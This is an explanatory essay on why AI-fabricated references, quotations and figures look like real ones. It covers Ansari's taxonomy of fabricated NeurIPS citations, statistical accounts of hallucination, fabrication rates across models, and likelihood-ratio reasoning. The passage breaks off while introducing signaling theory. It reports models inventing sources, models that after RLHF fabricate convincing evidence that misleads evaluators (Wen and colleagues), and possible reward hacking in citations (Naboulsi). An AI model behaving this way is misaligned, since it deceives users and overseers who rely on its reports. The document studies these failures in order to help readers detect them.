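# Why fabricated AI content cannot be recognised by its form, and what checking it costs the user

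## What a fabricated reference is and how it is put together

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the words before it. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to answer questions, draft reports and compile lists of sources. Much of their output is correct, but some is fabricated, which means that the model has invented something, such as a scientific paper that nobody wrote, and presented it as fact. Researchers mostly call this "hallucination". In *ChatGPT*, Emsley (2023) wanted to replace that word with "fabrications and falsifications" after trying the chatbot on a planned study of brain scans.

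A fabrication usually has the same surface form as a correct answer. Surface form is everything a reader can judge from the page alone, without knowing the subject, such as format, vocabulary, tone, length and how specific the details are. To learn more, the reader has to look elsewhere and check either whether the cited source, court case or quotation exists as described (an existence check), or whether a source that does exist contains what the text cites it for (a support check).

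A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist, or one whose details belong to no single real work. References are a good first example because anyone with access to a library database can usually find out whether a paper exists. Walters and Wilder (2023) examined 636 references in an early study, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated.

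### Three separate questions

Someone who distrusts a passage may be wondering whether an AI wrote it, whether it is false, or whether its source supports it. These questions are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

AI-written text can be true. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders and then looked up all 176 references. They judged 35 to be fabricated and found errors in another 64, but 77 were correct in every detail. People also produce bad references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) tracks citations that match no known publication, and because such citations existed before language models, it attributes only the later increase to AI. A failed lookup shows that a reference may be wrong, but not whether a person or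 an AI made the error.

A paper whose prose looks human-written can still contain fabricated references. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists fabricated references from the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference. Their company, GPTZero, sells software that looks for AI-written text and for references it cannot trace, and they ran both scans on each paper. The first scan did not flag the prose of one paper, on memory for event-based vision, but that paper's reference list includes a conference paper that does not exist. The clean scan is weak evidence about who wrote the text, since AI-written text remains hard to identify reliably, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

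Whether a source supports the claim it is cited for is a separate question. Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings students to Wikipedia as editors, runs their contributions through an AI detector called Pangram. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff treat a flag as a reason to look harder, not as proof. They ask the student to quote the source paragraph that supports each claim, and a student who can do so may keep the text. A claim that fails this test might still be true, since a source the student didn't cite might support it.

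### An invented conference paper, field by field

A reader can infer a lot from the few lines that cite the missing paper in that reference list. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), a study of GPTZero's 100 references, reproduces the reference as an example. It lists Zhipeng Zhang, Chang Liu, Shihan Wu and Yan Zhao as the authors and places the paper on pages 1–5 of the proceedings of ICASSP 2023, a large signal-processing conference.

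A reader who sees the four authors' names assumes that four people did the work and would answer for it. The names are ordinary, and a search for any one of them will probably turn up a real researcher, which feels like confirmation. GPTZero's staff found no paper by the four together. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes other models also recombining surnames that sound right for a field into a team that never published anything, and calls this pattern "author bricolage".

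The title is "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras". An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, and a transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, so the title describes a sensible project. It also has the acronym and colon that machine-learning researchers favour, and a specialist would have no reason to doubt it. But a search for the title finds no match. *CiteAudit* (2026) distinguishes titles that swap a technical term in a real title for a related one, titles that paraphrase a real one, and titles that a model composes freely within a topic. This one looks freely composed, though nobody can be sure without knowing what text the model had been given.

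ICASSP is a real conference, and readers infer from its name that reviewers accepted the paper and that a publisher keeps a copy. Both inferences would be sound if the paper were in the proceedings, but GPTZero's staff found no such paper there. The page range also gives the impression that whoever compiled the reference had the paper open, and five pages is a normal length for a conference paper.

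This reference has no volume number and no identifier. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), includes a reference to an invented journal article that has both. It cites pages 351–378 of volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, dated 2022. The volume number fits the year, and the pages fit the volume. The reference also has a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to each article so that links to it keep working. This DOI begins like others from the same journal but leads nowhere.

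A working DOI does not show that a reference is real, though readers tend to treat it as proof. Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references in the experiment by Linardon and colleagues, 21 opened a real but unrelated article and 12 failed. A dead DOI is also weak evidence of fabrication, because references to real works often contain errors. In the same experiment, 51 of the 135 DOIs given for real works were wrong, as were about 30% of the volume numbers and page ranges, compared with roughly 15% of titles, journals and author lists. Morley, in *The fake citation landscape*, gives a published example of a real clinical trial on tooth bleaching cited with a DOI that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even models with live search results invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses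 they cited.

An existence check therefore has to test the combination of details in a reference. Linardon and colleagues searched Google Scholar for each citation, then for the full author list, then for the full title. If nothing matched, they repeated the search in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat. Finally, they opened the named volume and issue of the journal and searched the publisher's website. They called a reference fabricated only if all these checks failed.

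### Ansari's five types

Ansari sorted the 100 NeurIPS references by their most prominent failure.

| Type | Share | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | An article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe", in a real engineering journal | A title search, then the contents of the cited volume |
| Partly corrupted details | 27% | Nine authors who did publish together in 2020, under the wrong title, volume, issue and pages | Comparison of every field with the real paper's record |
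| Real identifier on the wrong work | 4% | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", whose identifier opens a different paper | Opening the link and reading the title and authors there |
| Unfilled placeholders | 2% | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname", its address still "to be updated" | Reading the reference |
| Plausible title only | 1% | A 2023 piece on reverse-engineering parts of GPT-2, under the name "Nanda, N." | A title search or the author's list of publications |

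Four of the five types need an existence check, and the table shows how much the work varies. For a total fabrication, an empty search result nearly completes the check. Partly corrupted references take longer because the search finds a real paper. One of Ansari's examples cites MuSR, a real test of reasoning in language models. The reference omits two authors, adds someone who was not an author, and names a 2023 conference, though the paper appeared at a different one in 2024. Someone who searches for the title will find the paper and may well stop before checking these details.

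A misplaced identifier is worse for a hurried reader, because clicking it leads to a real paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* claims that a test for dead or invalid web addresses catches all five of Ansari's types. That can't be right for this type, since Ansari defines it by an identifier that works. Ansari also recorded a misplaced identifier as a secondary feature in 29 of the 100 references, so the problem is more common than the 4% figure suggests. Similarly, a plausible title was the main failure in one reference and a secondary feature in 63, including 50 of the 66 total fabrications.

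The percentages depend on one person's judgement, because Ansari coded all 100 references alone. Ansari also acknowledges that the line between total fabrication and partial corruption can be ambiguous. The headline result, that all 100 references combine several kinds of failure, follows at least partly from the procedure, which gave every reference both a primary and a secondary code.

GPTZero chose the references itself, and The Decoder notes that the company was using the analysis to promote its new citation checker. That gave it a reason to find many fabrications, though no obvious reason to favour one type over another. GPTZero says that people confirmed each case, and it published its lookup notes, which anyone can test. The larger worry is how the sample was selected. GPTZero's tool flags references it cannot find online, so fabrications that match no real work may be over-represented,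 and the sample comes from a single conference in a single field.

Other data show a roughly similar pattern. *HALLMARK* (2026) sorted 72 published cases under a different scheme and classed 40 of them, a little over half, as coherent but wholly fictional references. However, some of those cases come from the same GPTZero list, so the two results are only partly independent.

A fabricated reference to a paper called "Neuralrgb-d" appears in both the NeurIPS paper and the first version of an earlier preprint. Both titles contain the method name "NFL-BA", so it is more likely that one team carried its own mistake from draft to draft. Ansari's suggestion that a language model learned the reference from the preprint during training looks doubtful.

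### References made from real parts

The label "total fabrication" is also less exact than it sounds. Ansari defines it as no overlap with any real work, down to an invented venue, yet ICASSP and the journal in the Smith and Doe example both exist. The list also includes a supposed 2022 preprint called "Mineclip", with Mehdi Azabou as first author, which Ansari presents as invention from scratch with a misplaced identifier. After GPTZero published the list, the authors who had cited "Mineclip" supplied the reference they had meant: a real preprint, also with Azabou as first author, whose title begins "Mine your own view". An outsider with only the finished reference would have had trouble tracing it to the original from the surname and the syllable "Mine".

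Joe Shockman of Grounded AI, a company that sells citation checking to publishers, calls references assembled from real fragments "Frankenstein" citations. Naddaf and Quill analyse one, the same invented psychology article whose volume and page numbers fit so well. Its supposed first author, J. L. Schleider, has published on the subject of the title, single-session interventions for teenage mental health. The two supposed co-authors have published with Schleider, and words from the title appear in the three researchers' real papers. A reader who knows the field therefore has more reason than others to believe the article exists.

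A fabricated reference can also copy whole parts of a real one. Morley, who works for Grounded AI, found a citation that credited a real 2017 paper on fat cells in the journal *Diabetes* to three people who had nothing to do with it. The three are real researchers, and their names appear in the same order on a 2007 paper in *Cell*. In another case, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited a work of his that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference placed it in *Nature*, where it never appeared, and the DOI did not lead to it. A co-author of the dental paper said that a language model had suggested the citation, and the journal corrected it.

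Composites make it harder to distinguish fabricated references from careless ones, and researchers use different criteria to do so. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real if they could find a publication that closely matched both its title and its authors, even if every other detail was wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, defines fabrication more strictly. Repeated manual searches must fail, and the reference must contain demonstrably invented details, so an incomplete but identifiable reference does not count. GPTZero excludes spelling mistakes and dead links, which people also produce, but counts added or missing authors and paraphrased titles.

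*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) used a formula to classify references as real or fabricated. A reference could earn up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and it counted as real if it scored at least 80. A reference with the right title and year but invented authors could therefore count as real, whereas GPTZero's list treats a reference to a real preprint with nine invented authors as a fabrication. The formula can also reject genuine references. Naser's main results count references with 65 to 79 points as fabricated, but a follow-up check with web search judged 71 out of a sample of 75 to be genuine. The percentage of a model's references reported as fabricated means little without knowing the rule used to classify them, and the same is true of estimates of how many fabricated references have been published.

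### Real source, missing claim

Even a thorough existence check confirms only that the source exists and its details match. The source may still not support the sentence that cites it. Ansari's taxonomy has no category for this case because GPTZero's tool looks for references it cannot trace, and Ansari acknowledges that it would miss a correct citation that misrepresents its source.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a post from January 2026, suggests that this may be the more common failure. Staff examined Wikipedia articles that the detector Pangram had flagged as AI-written. Some cited invented sources, and the rest cited real and relevant ones. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification because they contained plausible sentences citing suitable sources that did not include the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence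 failed. The sample included only flagged articles, so the figure does not describe AI-assisted writing in general. It does show that the sources in a bibliography can all exist while supporting almost none of the article's text.

People also misreport their sources, and did so long before chatbots. Whether a person or a chatbot made the error, only the support check reveals it, and for that the reader has to open the source, find the relevant passage and understand it. If a reference gives the wrong page number, the correct one is on record somewhere, but a reader who finds that a source doesn't support a claim still doesn't know whether the claim is true.

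### Quotations, figures and lives

Fabrications outside the reference list are put together in the same way. A quotation has a speaker, an occasion, a date and wording. Suppose a chatbot attributes a sentence on pensions to a finance minister, in a budget speech that the minister did give. A quick search will confirm the speaker, occasion and date, just as it confirms the authors and venue in a composite reference, but the user needs the transcript to check whether the minister said the words. If the words are there, the user still has to check whether they support the claim, because the minister may have been summarising an opponent's view.

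A figure is harder to trace. "41% of small firms" gives a number and a population but usually no year, and no catalogue of statistics exists in which to look up a bare percentage. If the text names a survey, the reader can at least open it. The evidence from references gives some reason to suspect figures too, since numbers were the least reliable part even when the cited work was real. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that, across earlier studies, models get titles right most often and DOIs least often, and that volume and page numbers are unreliable in every model. The comparison is limited because page numbers are more arbitrary than most statistics.

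Biographical details can be false even when every name in them is real, and some fabricated references contain such details. GPTZero's list includes a 2014 article on the gender wage gap attributed to the economist Claudia Goldin. The subject suits her and the journal is one of the best known in economics, but the title matches none of her works, and the volume and pages belong to someone else's article. A model that writes "she published on this in 2014" in ordinary prose makes the same error but gives no volume number to look up. A reader can confirm that an article is not in a journal issue by checking the issue's complete table of contents, but no such list exists for the jobs a person has held or the prizes they have won. A search for those that finds nothing may only mean that nobody put the fact online.

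## Why models learn the form of an answer better than its facts

Language models get page numbers and identifiers wrong more often than titles and journals, and much of this pattern comes from how the models learn. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model processes a huge collection of human-written text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that does come next in the text.

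### One reference, token by token

Many medical journals would cite Walters and Wilder's paper on ChatGPT's references as "Walters WH, Wilder EI.", followed by the title and "Sci Rep 2023;13(1):14045".

Much of a reference is easy to predict. Initials follow a surname, and a semicolon follows the year. This pattern appears in millions of references with different names and numbers, so the model learns it as a rule. The volume number follows a narrower rule. Everything *Scientific Reports* published in 2023 is in volume 13, and the model learns that link from thousands of references. This is probably why the invented psychology article that Naddaf and Quill analysed had a volume number that fitted its year.

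The article number, 14045, belongs to this paper alone, and a model cannot work it out from the title. A model can produce the number reliably only by memorising it, and only copies of this one reference give the title and number together.

The training penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text. If the model gives the semicolon a probability of 99%, the penalty is 0.01. If it has narrowed the article number down to 20,000 equally likely candidates, the penalty is 9.9. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the right number. But learning one paper's number doesn't help it predict the next paper's, whereas every reference in the collection gives it more practice with semicolons.

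Suppose someone asks the trained model for this reference, and the model has learned the format but not the number. After "13(1):" it spreads nearly all the probability thinly over thousands of plausible numbers. The software picks one, and the reader sees only that number, so a guess looks the same as a memorised fact.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday in day-and-month format, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three answers have the requested format, but none is correct, since his birthday is in autumn.

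Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that produced whole references at once would still have to spread its probability over numbers it had not memorised. They therefore reject the explanation that models fabricate because they write word by word and can start a sentence that they cannot finish truthfully.

Older models had the same gaps in their facts but were much worse at form. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because the pronoun that decides it is too far back. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that such models often wrote nonsense, which made their errors easy to spot.

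### The bound from facts seen once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) worked out a statistical limit on memorising facts that follow no pattern. Their running example is who ate what for lunch, where and when.

Suppose ten documents each report one lunch. One lunch appears in four of the documents, another in three, and three more appear once each. The chance that an eleventh document will report a lunch that none of the ten mentions can be estimated as three in ten, the share of documents whose lunch appears only once. This classic estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

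If a model imitates the source of these documents well, about 30% of its output will therefore describe lunches that are not in its training data. The training data doesn't show which other lunches took place, and far more lunches are possible than real, so nearly all of that 30% will be false.

The theorem makes this exact. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

fabrication rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

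where n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in real text. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero: the statements to which it gives a certain probability make up that same share of what people write.

If n is a million, 200,000 of the documents contain a fact found nowhere else, a million falsehoods are possible for every fact, and miscalibration is 0.02, then the bound is 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.17. At least 17% of the facts this model generates are therefore false. The theorem would guarantee nothing if every fact appeared at least twice, because the first term would be zero. It also guarantees nothing for the ten lunches, because the last term is larger than 1 when n is ten.

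The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact of this kind, all the documents are true, they are independent samples from a world that does not change, and nobody prompts the model. Most of these assumptions make errors less likely. False training data, for example, would only add errors. The result depends more on the assumption that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement much more likely than another. The bound weakens when facts are easier to predict, for example if many people eat the same lunch every day.

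The framework also has an odd definition of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact under this definition is a statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore "hallucinate" if it stated something true that Wikipedia does not contain.

Fabricated references are the best-known case of the problem, but Kalai and Vempala say their bound probably does not explain them. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on a university page and in several indexes, so few references occur only once. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as the cause instead, since a model has a finite number of internal settings and must use them for article titles as well as everything else it learns from the training text.

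Some recent evidence fits that suggestion. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models of different sizes from several developers. Each developer's smallest model identified fewer real papers than its larger ones. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the share of answers that named a real paper with a working identifier rose from 0.9% in the smallest to 12.9% in the largest. Larger models may differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity.

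### Why writing is harder than marking

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues covers all kinds of errors, including errors about facts that follow a pattern. It compares writing statements with marking them true or false.

Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random but plausible falsehoods. Any language model can sort this pile. If E is the number of plausible falsehoods, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The paper proves that

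error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (truths ÷ falsehoods) − miscalibration

The factor of two comes from adding two kinds of mistake. Suppose the sorting accepts 10% of the falsehoods and rejects 10% of the truths, with the truths weighted by how often they occur. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of falsehoods, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model writes. If the model is calibrated, about another 10% of its writing must be low-probability statements, nearly all of them false. The writing error is therefore about 20%, while the sorting error is 10% because it averages over the two halves of the pile.

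Modern models rarely misspell words but often get birthdays wrong, because spelling has patterns that help a model tell right from wrong and birthdays don't. For facts like birthdays, the paper recovers the seen-once bound and extends it to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound can't be made much stronger, because a calibrated method described in the paper has an error rate barely above the share of facts seen once.

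Both results apply to base models, which have only been through pretraining. Chatbots are trained further, and the mathematics does not imply that they must fabricate. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a simple program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and answers everything else with "I don't know". The program never fabricates, but it is badly calibrated because people write "I don't know" far less often than it does, so the bound does not constrain it.

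Real models move partly in this direction. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which both papers reproduce, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after later training. The theorems therefore explain where fabrication comes from, but not why it persists in products that their developers could have trained to abstain.

### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame fabrication on the way the field scores its models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so the best strategy is always to guess. The guess should also be specific, since a vague answer such as "sometime in autumn" would earn nothing on a question about someone's birthday. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting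 uncertainty, and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and a blank earns 0. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 75% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for a blank. If it is less sure, guessing lowers its expected score.

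The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much it explains, because the paper reports no experiment in which different scoring produced a model that fabricates less. A developer can also train a model to abstain however leaderboards score it, and at least one seems to have done so. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests for a reference.

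### What preference training adds

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers and then on people's preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters lack the time to check facts, their ratings will partly reflect the form of the answers.

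Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect by comparing small models of that period, with about 7 billion parameters each, before and after RLHF. The models answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for their choice, and wrote short programs. For the questions, the researchers trained models with two different reward signals. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program, and paid more for correct judgements.

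| Task and reward signal | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, an automatic stand-in for human checks | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although the models were hardly more often right. In the first setup, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the programs written after training.

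The models fabricated evidence both before and after RLHF, but RLHF made the fabrications more convincing. Before it, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Afterwards, in one case, invented economic statistics persuaded an evaluator that a wrong answer was right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often. This points to the reward signal as the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

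Three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, so the experiment shows what happens when evaluators can't check properly. Preference training can also reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters are likely to recognise as errors.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for a similar effect in references. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models (three base models and three later training stages of each). On questions with real but obscure sources, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated or misused citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last stage.

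Base models seldom cite anything, however, which accounts for much of their apparent honesty. In one family, 5.3% of the base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% of the finished version's. Most of the increase came when the models learned to imitate example answers written for users, before any preference training.

In Naboulsi's clearest result, changing only the prompt to ask for citations raised the rate in the trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%, but lowered it in the base models from 9.0% to 0.8%. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the rise. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, without any data on which citations existed. It scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

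Naboulsi preregistered a prediction that if rewards were teaching models to bluff, fabrication would rise most on obscure questions, where the incentive to bluff is strongest. Instead, it rose about as much on easy ones. Learning to follow instructions could explain the rest, since a model that does so will supply references on request whether or not it has any. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

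### Fabrication by topic and by field

If models fabricate what they have not memorised, they should fabricate more on subjects with little training text. Linardon and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers on more and less studied mental disorders, and Naser interprets the result as a sign that the model fabricated more where its training data was sparse. Naser also cites an economics study in which GPT-3.5 became less reliable as prompts became more specialised.

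A medical study gives more mixed support. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on 10 March 2026 for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive-care treatment of brain injury and stroke. They used the ordinary paid websites with web search switched off. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one. They found an inaccuracy in 55.0%, counting errors as small as a typo in a page number, and no matching publication for 28.3%.

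The prompt prohibited fabrication but required exactly ten papers per topic, all from 2020 or later. A model that could recall only six could not meet both requirements.

Across the three models, the share of fabricated references ranged from 6.7% on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage to 50.0% on monitoring the brain with several instruments at once, but the pattern differed between models. On dangerously high pressure inside the skull, GPT-5.3 fabricated seven of its ten references and Grok-4 none. On delayed loss of blood supply after a haemorrhage, GPT-5.3 fabricated three and Grok-4 nine. If scarce literature were the whole explanation, both models should have done badly on the same topics. But each of these counts comes from a single session, and one bad session can spoil all ten references.

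The account also predicts which parts of a reference models should get wrong. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it, again without web search. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal was right in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors in only 51.7%. The models usually had the right first author and invented the others. This is probably because the first author and year appear whenever another paper mentions a work with several authors in its text, as in "Topaz et al., 2026", while the coauthors' names appear only in full references.

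The same study gives some evidence against another explanation, that models repeat fabricated references from their training data. Fifty of the 69 passages had appeared in print with a fabricated reference in that position. The references the models supplied for those passages bore little resemblance to the published fabrications, and the identifiers almost never matched.

### Current rates, without web search

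In the test by Topaz and colleagues, 55.4% of the answers across all 26 models contained a fabricated reference. Among answers from the five models released in 2026, 35.3% contained one and 31.8% were correct in every field. The table also includes the results from Seifi and Seyfi.

| Model | Test | Fabricated | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Seifi and Seyfi | 8% | 77% free of any error |
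| Claude Opus 4.8 | Topaz and colleagues | 10.2% | Declined 52.1% of requests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Topaz and colleagues | 13.0% | 19.9% correct in every field |
| GPT-5.3 | Seifi and Seyfi | 27% | 31% free of any error |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Topaz and colleagues | 33.6% | Lower than 10 of the 15 proprietary models |
| Grok-4 | Seifi and Seyfi | 50% | 27% free of any error |
| Ministral 3B | Topaz and colleagues | 98.4% | No real paper with a working identifier |

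Claude Opus 4.8 had a low fabrication rate partly because it did not always supply a reference. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated, a higher share than for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most accurate model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 54.6% of its answers correct in every field, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 48.1%. The test included no models released after May 2026.

The rates from the two studies are not comparable. Seifi and Seyfi let a model choose any ten recent papers on a topic, so it could offer the ones it had memorised best. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit a particular sentence, and most of those sentences had already received a fabricated reference once, so they may be harder than average to find references for.

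A lower rate of fabrication per reference does not always mean that a user meets fewer fabrications. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a paper on research-level mathematics, compared models from 2025 with their 2026 successors in the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more, and the number of fabricated references per answer rose in all four pairs, several-fold in three of them, even where the share of fabricated references did not rise. The paper conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so that without the tools the models keep citing and invent what they would otherwise have looked up.

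### What retrieval changes

With retrieval, a model no longer has to memorise the article number. The search result puts "14045" into the text the model is continuing, and copying the number is far easier than recalling it from training. For the same reason, Topaz and colleagues recommend that retrieval supply the whole record, so that the model does not have to fill in any coauthors.

Copying can still fail. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may corrupt or invent details while it processes the results. The search may also miss the right document. Naboulsi cites a 2025 evaluation that reported fabrication rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, which query a database of cases before they answer. When a search finds nothing useful, the model goes back to answering from memory. Kalai and colleagues point out that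 right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess in that situation.

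## When the look of an answer is evidence, and when it is not

A model that has memorised an article number prints it in the same way as a model that is guessing. Whether a reader can learn anything from the look of a reference therefore depends on how often fabricated ones look different. The argument that a reader learns almost nothing has three steps:

1. A feature of a text is evidence about its truth only if the feature appears at different rates in true and in fabricated text.
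2. A language model gives its true and its fabricated statements the same form.
3. Seeing that form should therefore leave the reader's estimate almost where it was.

Step 1 follows from probability theory. Step 2 is a claim about how present models behave, and it has exceptions.

### The argument in numbers

The likelihood ratio measures how much a feature should change a reader's mind. It is the rate at which the feature appears in fabricated items divided by the rate in real ones. The reader multiplies the prior odds of fabrication by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a feature whose ratio is far from 1 is a diagnostic cue.

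Suppose a list of 1,000 references includes 100 fabricated ones. The format is correct in 98% of the real references and 95% of the fabricated ones. A database lookup finds 97% of the real references and 5% of the fabricated ones, because a few fabrications resemble a real paper closely enough to match. These figures are illustrative.

| What the reader learns | Real references (of 900) | Fabricated references (of 100) | Chance of fabrication |
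|---|---|---|---|
| The format is correct | 882 | 95 | 9.7% |
| The format is faulty | 18 | 5 | 22% |
| The database has the work | 873 | 5 | 0.6% |
| The database has no such work | 27 | 95 | 78% |

Before any check, the chance of fabrication is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Correct format has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.97, so it lowers the estimate only to 9.7%. A failed lookup has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.03, or about 32, which raises the estimate from 10% to 78%.

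Faulty format is a better cue than correct format, because it more than doubles the estimated chance that a reference is fabricated. But only 23 of the 1,000 references have it, and a reader who checked just those would catch 5 of the 100 fabrications. Even ten independent features, each as weak a cue as correct format, would together lower the estimate only from 10% to 7.5%. Format, vocabulary and tone aren't independent, since the same model produces all of them.

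The experiment by Linardon and colleagues provides figures for one such feature, the presence of a DOI. GPT-4o gave a DOI for 33 of its 35 fabricated references and for 135 of its 141 real ones. Fabrications made up 19.9% of all the references and 19.6% of those with a DOI, so the presence of a DOI was almost no evidence that a reference was real. Opening the DOI was much more informative. None of the 84 references whose DOI led to the cited work was fabricated, compared with 39% of the 84 whose DOI was wrong or dead. These figures come from one model and six literature reviews, so another model could give different ones.

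A reader can go wrong by using an outdated ratio. Suppose a reader believes that only 10% of fabricated references are correctly formatted, because someone inventing a reference usually makes a mistake. After seeing a correctly formatted reference from the imaginary list, this reader would lower the estimated chance that it is fabricated from 10% to 1.1%, when the right answer is 9.7%.

### Why good form used to mean something

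When people wrote all the references, it was reasonable to take exact details as a sign that the writer had got them from somewhere. Inventing authors, a volume and page numbers that fitted the journal and the year took longer than the minute needed to copy real ones from the paper itself, and it risked embarrassment. Exact details were always weaker evidence that the source supported the claim, because a writer could copy a reference from another paper's list without opening the work.

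Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) sets out an economic model of this kind of evidence, with education as the signal. In the version that *Signaling to Experts* uses as its running example, workers know how productive they are, but employers have to judge. Education doesn't make workers more skilled, but it is harder for less productive workers to get, so it can still serve as a signal.

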